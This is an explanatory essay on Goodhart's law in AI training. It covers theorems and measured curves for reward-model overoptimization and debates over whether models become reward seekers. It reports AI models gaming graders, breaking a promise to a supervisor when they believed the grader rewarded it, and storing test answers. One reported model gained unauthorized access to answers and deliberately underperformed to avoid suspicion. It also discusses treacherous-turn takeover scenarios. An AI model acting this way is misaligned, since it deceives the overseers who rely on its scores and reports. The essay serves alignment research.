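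### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, but study the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. They call the effect *weak* Goodhart when this correlation approaches zero, making further optimization useless, and *strong* Goodhart when it turns negative, making further optimization harmful. The table gives three of their results for independent error.

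| Goal | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Falls towards zero very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Reaches zero and stays there | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches zero | Rises, then falls back to its average |

Independent noise can make the correlation between G and the score negative among selected options. Suppose the density of the error falls with the fifth power of its size. An error known to exceed x then averages 4x/3, so the average excess over x grows with x. With a selection threshold of 10, an option with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its score averages 13.3. An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and its score averages 13.0. Among the selected options, the better one therefore tends to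 have the lower score.

When a proxy's errors follow a power law, optimizing for it can start to do harm early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal should not be used to select fewer than about half of the options, and that selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Few organizations have a proxy that good, but many have proxies whose errors don't follow a power law.

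Majka and El-Mhamdi changed the definitions in their 2025 paper. There, strong Goodhart means that the expected goal falls to its lowest possible value, and weak Goodhart means that it stays below some level short of its maximum. The last row of the table is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one.

### A penalty for moving away from the base model

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer x with probability P₀(x) and the trained one with probability P(x), the divergence is

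KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / P₀(x))

It is zero if nothing has changed. The hope is that a model near its starting point can't exploit the reward model much.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward has a heavy tail under the original model, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with a probability of 1/t³. A trained model could produce rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, which would add about 10 points to its average at a divergence of about 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), or 0.16. It could add the same 10 points at a divergence of only 0.0003 by producing rewards above a million in one answer out of 100,000 and leaving nearly all the others unchanged. If the original rewards instead followed a bell curve with variance 1, even the first change would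 require a divergence of about 5,000.

The proof shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. When errors are light-tailed and independent, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite, that relaxing the penalty lets the true goal rise without limit if it has no upper bound. A developer could also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But a capped reward would give a trading program no incentive to limit the size of a very large loss.

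Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Rewards for random text and for a chatbot's answers were mostly consistent with light tails, although one of Starling's samples was ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high rewards found nothing that a model could exploit for a large gain at a small divergence. Giving the best result 1% of the time would have raised Starling's average reward by only about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.35, roughly the same divergence as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, and both reward models are now old and small. The bugs that coding agents exploit may behave quite differently, because an agent that finds one can get the full score immediately.

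### When the error depends on the goal

The reassuring results for light tails all assume that the error is independent of the goal. A reader who reviewed Thomas and Kwa's post finds this implausible. In the reader's example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of artificial faces, and that failure doesn't resemble random noise. Thomas and Kwa also expect the assumption to fail, because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, so errors may differ between good and bad plans.

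Kwa and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A grader judges very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one unit of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero for every kind of answer. Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from middling answers, so the expected goal ends up at no more than 1, however high the threshold. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the better middling answers reach a high score more often.)

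Selection can also do worse than a random choice when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection gets stronger, it favors the options with the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Measuring the mean and variance of a grader's error would not reveal this problem.

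Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result for bell curves can still hold when the goal and the error are dependent, but they get a much worse result for a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. In their example, the goal is never negative, and its expected value among options whose error exceeds x is (η/x)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. When x is ten times η, the expected goal is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The lighter tail gives the worse outcome because it makes large errors so rare that they occur only when the goal is almost zero. The example shows that the tail of the error alone isn't enough to judge a proxy, but it doesn't show that lighter tails are generally dangerous, because they designed it to have this property.

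Such errors can arise when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose taste is a weighted average of an original taste and everything recommended so far. The measure used to score recommendation algorithms gives the original taste the weight of 50 recommendations, but the correct weight is 5, so it underestimates how far the user will drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the highest measured score reached a real satisfaction of only 986, less than 2% of the 56,539 reached by the best algorithm for the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it illustrates how a test on past data can miss the effects of deployment.

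If a proxy's errors are larger or more one-sided in some regions than in others, strong selection favours those regions, and the average relationship between the proxy and the goal stops holding. The regressional effect then begins to resemble the extremal one.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this more directly. A person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of all four, while the proxy is the sum of the first two, which are easier to measure. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100.

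Suppose the system starts with a chronological feed, which is good for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimization | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early on, a small loss of diversity produces a large gain in revenue, so the proxy and utility rise together. Later, the same loss produces less revenue, but the optimizer keeps reducing diversity because the proxy doesn't count it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it further to raise the proxy a little more.

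Their main theorem shows that fully optimizing any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem holds if and only if no attribute can grow without limit while total utility stays above a fixed level. Roughly, this condition means that gains in one attribute can't make up for losses in another indefinitely. In the table, the loss is small because the attributes can't fall below zero. If well-being could fall to −100, and lowering it freed resources for the proxy, the loss would be much larger.

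The remedy they analyze is to let people revise the proxy as the world changes. Someone who saw diversity falling at the middle stage could add it to the proxy. This works in their model, but it requires a person who notices the loss and can still change the objective.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Adding missing attributes to a proxy one at a time may not be enough to make it safe for a very capable agent to maximize. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences the proxy must contain before it is safe. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance.

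They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, with results that are probably terrible. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V somewhere between these two. The theorem then requires the proxy to contain at least

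(1 / a) × D(V, v) bits

of information about the true preferences. Here v is roughly the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The number a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.

With a threshold of V = 0.5 and v at one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If a, the probability that the agent can achieve any given outcome, were only one in a billion, the proxy would need D/a, or about 9 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many choices. The number is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to describe safe ones for a huge number of situations.

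The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is false for people and reward models, because both generalize. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that a given group would be about as hard for the agent to reach as a given outcome. That argument seems weak for broad groups. "The power grid keeps working" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could almost always bring one of them about. If human preferences divided the world that coarsely, *a* would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to about 9 bits. The size of the danger in this model therefore depends on how finely preferences distinguish between outcomes, which nobody has measured.

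Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However few bits a designer can supply, some proxy within that limit does better than ignorance, provided that the agent optimizes it only weakly. The theorem doesn't imply that every poor proxy is useful under weak optimization. It does mean that the same proxy can be helpful when a limited agent optimizes it and catastrophic when a stronger one does, so good results today are weak evidence about more capable systems.

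### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of such a curve in 2022. They wanted to compare a proxy with the true goal at many levels of optimization, but collecting that many human judgments would have cost too much. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

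For best-of-n selection, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers, the divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a new experiment up to n = 60,000, a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards.

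The table works out the formula for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain with α alone | Gain with α and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = α/β = 5. The last row lies far outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested. Within that range, the gain for these values declines only slightly after the peak, and most of it comes from the first hundred answers.

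For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d × (α − β × ln d). This method needed a much larger divergence for the same improvement, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization across methods. A KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the formula to different Goodhart effects. Proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d. With normal distributions, regressional error would only make the gold score rise less steeply, so they interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional loss. They attribute the gold score's decline, and therefore β, mostly to extremal effects, which grow as optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had smaller β, which they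 take as a sign of greater robustness.

This division is an interpretation, because Gao and colleagues did not manipulate the two effects separately. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline came from errors that depended on the goal, or possibly from heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's proxies. Either could produce a β without any change of regime. Part of the loss in slope may also be causal, since these data can't separate causal effects from regressional ones. Adversarial effects are missing because these GPT-3 models were too weak to produce them, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas may not hold for stronger models.

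If the interpretation is right, fresh data should reduce one of the losses but leave the loss in slope. Using their formula and some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 1.4. They did not test this prediction.

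### Revisions in 2026

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold score, but they had no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the optimizer learns about them only from m comparisons between pairs. The expected gain can then be no higher than

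σ × √(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pm)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Either the divergence or the data sets the limit, whichever is smaller. Data are a slow way to raise it. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%. The divergence of best-of-n grows with ln n, so a developer who follows the formula would increase the number of candidate answers roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

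Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used 1,000 questions from Chatbot Arena for training and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold score grew with √(ln m), as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, √(ln m) fit the data only slightly better than ln m (an R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but clearly better than m or √m. For the larger proxies without labeling noise, its advantage over ln m was statistically significant.

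In their model, a developer who optimizes beyond what the data support reaches a ceiling, but the theorem does not predict the fall in true score that Gao and colleagues found. One would expect this from a model built on independent bell curves.

A sharp decline does appear in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The task was creative writing, and the gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes for stories. The proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one, some directly and others after reasoning in writing. The researchers then trained a story-writing model on a proxy's judgments of new pairs of the model's own stories.

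The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model on existing stories more often than the judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained with them reached a lower peak gold rating. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, a drop large enough that the gold model would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. With the matching judge that answered directly, the writer peaked at 961. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the writer.

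Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. The gold model agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of story pairs, and a smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the result supports an important part of the extremal account, because accuracy on ordinary examples did not predict which proxy would remain reliable once a model had optimized against it.

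### Which variants have a theorem or a curve

| Variant | Theorem about rising optimization | Measured curve |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Yes, for several kinds of error | Partly, as the loss in slope found by Gao and colleagues |
| Extremal | Yes, for omitted attributes and for rewards with too little information | Yes, a decline, but its cause is an inference |
| Causal | None in these works | None in these works |
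| Adversarial | None in these works | None in these works |

The theorems on regressional and extremal Goodhart describe optimizers far stronger than any real one, and the experimental curves use gold models to measure performance, though these models are themselves proxies for human judgment. Researchers therefore know that further optimization can reduce true performance and have seen this happen in the laboratory, but they can't yet predict when the decline would begin in a real product.

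The closest evidence on causal Goodhart is Meta's test with heart reactions, which had three data points and no true measure of helpfulness. A gold model would make a better test fairly easy, because it can score any answer. Researchers could pair padded answers with naturally long ones that have the same proxy score, using only lengths common in the training data. Any gap between their gold scores as optimization increases would be a causal effect.

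A curve for adversarial Goodhart effects would be harder to obtain. Hennessy and Goodhart's model of people who inflate their inputs gives a formula for manipulation, but assumes that everyone faces known, smoothly rising costs. An AI agent looking for a way around its grader may fail for a long time and then succeed completely. Gao and colleagues suggest that adversarial effects could bring abrupt changes of this kind, which a smooth curve measured on weaker models would not predict.

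## Which variant alignment researchers expect to dominate

Few alignment researchers have made forecasts in terms of the four variants. Most describe a way advanced AI could go wrong, which may resemble one variant or several. They also answer different questions, since the dominant variant could be the most frequent, the most damaging, or the hardest to correct.

### Forecasts of serious failure

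In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign variant but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. He links adversarial Goodhart to a much worse outcome, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has enough power to take over. In this case, the goal is an AI that does what people want forever, and the proxy is good behavior in training, when the AI is still too weak to take over. An AI that intends to act differently later has every reason to behave perfectly during training.

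Suppose that half of a developer's candidate models misbehave openly, 49% are safe, and 1% are waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. A test that rejects all the openly bad models works as intended, but it doubles the share of waiting models from 1% to 2%, because only half the candidates remain.

Garrabrant's tentative remedy is to optimize a very simple proxy very hard, but avoiding one variant this way can cause another. A search for an elaborate plan to reach Mars might find one that builds a superintelligence, which gets the travelers there and then kills them. If speed is the only criterion, a plan that includes building a superintelligence might lose to a faster one that doesn't. But the fastest plan would probably involve more acceleration than a human body can survive, which is an extremal failure.

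In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant roughly forecast the order in which the effects will appear as optimization increases. They expect regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones. The Bayesian correction for regressional errors could in principle handle extremal ones too, but only if the regulator's prior beliefs anticipate what might go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Strong search makes this difficult because it selects the proposals that look best according to those same beliefs, including any that the beliefs badly overrate. Adversarial effects come last because only a powerful search is likely to find hostile strategies. This order makes sense for adversaries that the search itself produces, but human adversaries can appear much earlier. For example, a player can lie about his height to a scout who is choosing between only two people.

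Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his essay *Goodhart's Curse* that a powerful search for high proxy values will in effect select for plans that the proxy overrates. Suppose a proxy rates all but one in a million plans correctly, and overrates the rest so much that they score higher than any correctly rated plan. A search through 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of choosing an overrated one, while a search through 10 million almost certainly will. This argument doesn't require anyone to be hostile, and it covers both regressional and extremal errors.

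Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described two kinds of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the gradual kind, which needs only causal and extremal effects, AI makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported life satisfaction. People fix the worst problems as they notice them, but they slowly lose the ability to steer society. In the other kind, which is adversarial, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well for as long as this helps them gain it. Many of these systems might then fail at once during a crisis. Christiano considered both kinds important and expected them to interact.

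Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A model never satisfies its training objective perfectly, because its capacity, data and computing time are limited. The objective also leaves out part of what the developers want. Human preferences are complex and a proxy can miss them in many ways, so Maier and colleagues expect the errors to have heavy tails, which can make strong optimization harmful. They also appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and resist correction. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, since nobody can tell in advance the point at which it becomes harmful.

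The step from complex preferences to heavy tails seems weak. Complexity makes errors likely, but it doesn't determine how quickly very large errors become rare, and not knowing how heavy a tail is isn't evidence that it is heavy. The proposed limit also has to lie below the breaking point, so a developer who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether the limit is low enough. Maier and colleagues acknowledge critics of instrumental convergence, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, but their conclusion that humans would lose control still depends on that thesis.

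### Reasons to doubt these forecasts

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the assumption that training on reward produces a model that wants reward. He argues that reward mainly strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. For example, the racing boat that learned to circle for points might circle by accident early in training, and the points would strengthen the habit. The habit would then keep the boat from trying other routes, even if some scored higher, whereas an agent that wanted points would have a reason to try them.

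If Turner is right, Yudkowsky's argument applies to the training process, which searches for high scores, but may not apply to the trained model. A model that acts from habit can fail in a causal or extremal way, but it isn't exploiting its knowledge of the proxy. Turner describes what to expect by default and doesn't rule out models that seek reward. The main reply is that seeking reward works in nearly every training environment, so enough training may favor it over a collection of separate habits.

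Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic that developers can prevent such failures. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they point out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network and rerun it in any situation, which no parent or employer can do with a person. They also expect AI to learn human values early, because these values appear throughout the training text and are simple enough for children to learn. They put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

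Some results suggest that training can instill good behavior. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach models beneficial traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Behavior improved on most of more than 50 benchmarks, and the improvements persisted when testers tried to undermine them. But developers' access to every number in a network helps only if they know what to change, and training uses a proxy to choose the changes. A benchmark of good behavior is also a proxy, and a model that optimized only for its score might do just as well on it.

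Another objection is that theory can't predict the outcome at all, because a real proxy's errors probably depend on the goal. The same error tails could then lead to disaster, no effect or even an unexpected benefit, depending on how good the most overrated options are. If a grader overrates essays with an elegant style, the essays it overrates most might still be decent. But if it overrates programs that disable their own tests, the programs it selects may be useless.

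Those who still expect harm reply that an outcome whose value someone has hugely overestimated is unlikely to be good by luck. They add that most everyday measures work only because people notice when they fail and revise them, so a fixed proxy is especially risky. The objection is also weaker against adversarial Goodhart, because an adversary deliberately looks for errors that serve its own goal.

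### Testing whether later models side with the grader

Turner's account and the forecasts of adversarial failure differ on how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which researchers can partly measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

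Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that tries to please users from one that tries to please its grader, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore generated thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which graders reward programs that use double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Python treats both marks the same way, so neither choice makes a program better. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

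The measure is the difference in behavior between the two copies. Suppose the first copy, which believes that the grader wants double quotation marks, uses them in 70% of its programs, and the second, which believes that users want them, uses them in 30%. The gap is then 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. It would be 100 for a model that always followed the grader, 0 for one that ignored both sides, and −100 for one that always followed users. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

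Højmark and colleagues repeated this with two other style choices and two other rivals to the grader (OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law). On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against every rival. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the gaps changed much less, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

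The researchers then replaced the style choice with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. The documents described the grader as favoring one option and OpenAI's leadership as favoring the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
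|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested the two versions only under that condition would have picked the late version and missed how much its honesty depended on the grader.

This behavior comes close to adversarial Goodhart, since the late version acted on its beliefs about the proxy and against what it believed its developers wanted. It does not establish that the model was planning a treacherous turn, because Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid modification or gain influence. Only a model with some further aim has a reason to behave well and wait. One that wants approval for its own sake might cheat whenever it expects to get away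 with it, which would give developers more chances to catch it.

Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provide a check on the method. Averaged over the three rivals, the gap on one style choice rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The o3 results, however, come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed more than the models' beliefs.

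*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It probably received much less of this training than o3, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward but doesn't always do so, which is compatible with Turner's view.

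### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe mathematically how training spreads such behavior. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a model trait more or less common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research co-wrote the paper.

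A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which illustrates the basic idea. If each answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, then

change in the trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and 20 of them reason about the grader. Of those 20, 15 earn a reward of 1, as do 40 of the other 80. The rest earn 0. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is 0.15 − 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.04, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.55 gives 0.07. The share of answers that reason about the grader therefore rises from 20% to 27%, which equals their share of the rewarded answers (15 of 55). Real training usually takes smaller steps, but the share still rises.

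A trait can spread even if it doesn't earn the reward itself. In the paper's simplest experiment, reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that correlated with quality still spread. It could not spread if no action showed it. This may be one reason adversarial strategies appear late, since a model has to try such a strategy at least occasionally before training can strengthen it.

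Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In a training run of 1,000 updates, for example, a habit that helps in only one environment might gain 1 unit of strength from each update there, while reward-seeking gains 0.1 units from every update in any environment.

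| Number of environments | Updates in each | Strength of each local habit | Strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

With 20 environments, reward-seeking is twice as strong as any local habit, although each update strengthens it much less. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at first. Both calculations assume that what a model learns about reward in one environment carries over to others. If graders had little in common, reward-seeking would lose much of its advantage.

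This prediction matters because varied training is also a standard way to correct bad habits. In one experiment, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin around in training would discourage that habit, but it would not discourage reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward would collect the coin wherever it was. Varied training could therefore reduce causal and extremal failures while making adversarial ones more likely.

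The o3 study doesn't test this prediction, because it follows one run as training continues. A direct test would compare runs with the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments. Other motives may also score as well as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that could do very well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation, for instance, could help a model that follows its developers' wishes earn nearly as much reward, so training would be less likely to replace that motive.

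### Most frequent, most damaging or hardest to correct

An invented example shows how the answer can change with the meaning of "dominate". Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions using the same proxy.

| Variant | Failures | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Causal | 100 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Adversarial | 1 | $5 million | $5 million |

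Regressional failures are by far the most frequent, but the single adversarial failure costs the most. If that failure had only a 10% chance of happening, its expected cost would be $500,000, and causal failures would cost the most. Two people could therefore agree on how bad each failure would be but disagree about which one matters most, because they disagree about how likely the adversarial failure is.

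The least controversial question is which variant occurs most often. Regressional effects are the most common almost by definition, as Garrabrant implies when he calls them the hardest to avoid. Among failures that developers would call misalignment, shortcuts are now common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs as routinely storing test answers, training on test data and playing down problems to score well. It describes this behavior as somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a real pursuit of high scores. Many of these failures are therefore currently causal, and some may be becoming adversarial.

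The researchers disagree much more about *damage*. Garrabrant's treacherous turn and Maier and colleagues' loss of control would be enormous adversarial failures, while Yudkowsky's argument allows for a disaster without an adversary. In Christiano's gradual scenario, ordinary measurement errors could together do great damage, even if no single error does. Belrose and Pope disagree with the others mainly about probability. Their 1% estimate is compatible with a takeover being the worst possible outcome, and even a 1% chance of a large enough loss could outweigh many common failures.

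*Difficulty of correction* gives the strongest case for adversarial Goodhart, because an adversary, unlike random noise, can change in response to a correction. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. They also cite an Anthropic report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the right answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to catch this. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

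Extremal failures are also hard to correct if they arrive without warning, but developers who survive one can study it without the failure adapting to them. Causal failures can persist because correcting them may mean giving up something developers value. Facebook, for example, was unwilling to lose much engagement to reduce harmful content. Christiano's gradual scenario involves the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because the people who could correct a proxy may have come to depend on it.

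Separating these meanings resolves some of the disagreement. Turner's claim that most models act from habit is compatible with Garrabrant's claim that the few that don't are the most dangerous. Redwood Research's description of everyday shortcuts doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's argument either, because Redwood describes what is common now and Yudkowsky is arguing about what a much stronger search would find.

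Belrose and Pope and those who expect adversarial failures still disagree about whether developers can find and remove such behavior in time. Højmark and colleagues' results can't settle this because their versions of o3 had no safety training. Repeating the experiment on finished models would help. A gap near zero after safety training would support Belrose and Pope, provided the models had really absorbed the fictional documents. A large gap in models that pass ordinary safety tests would be strong evidence that those tests reward good behavior without establishing why it occurs.
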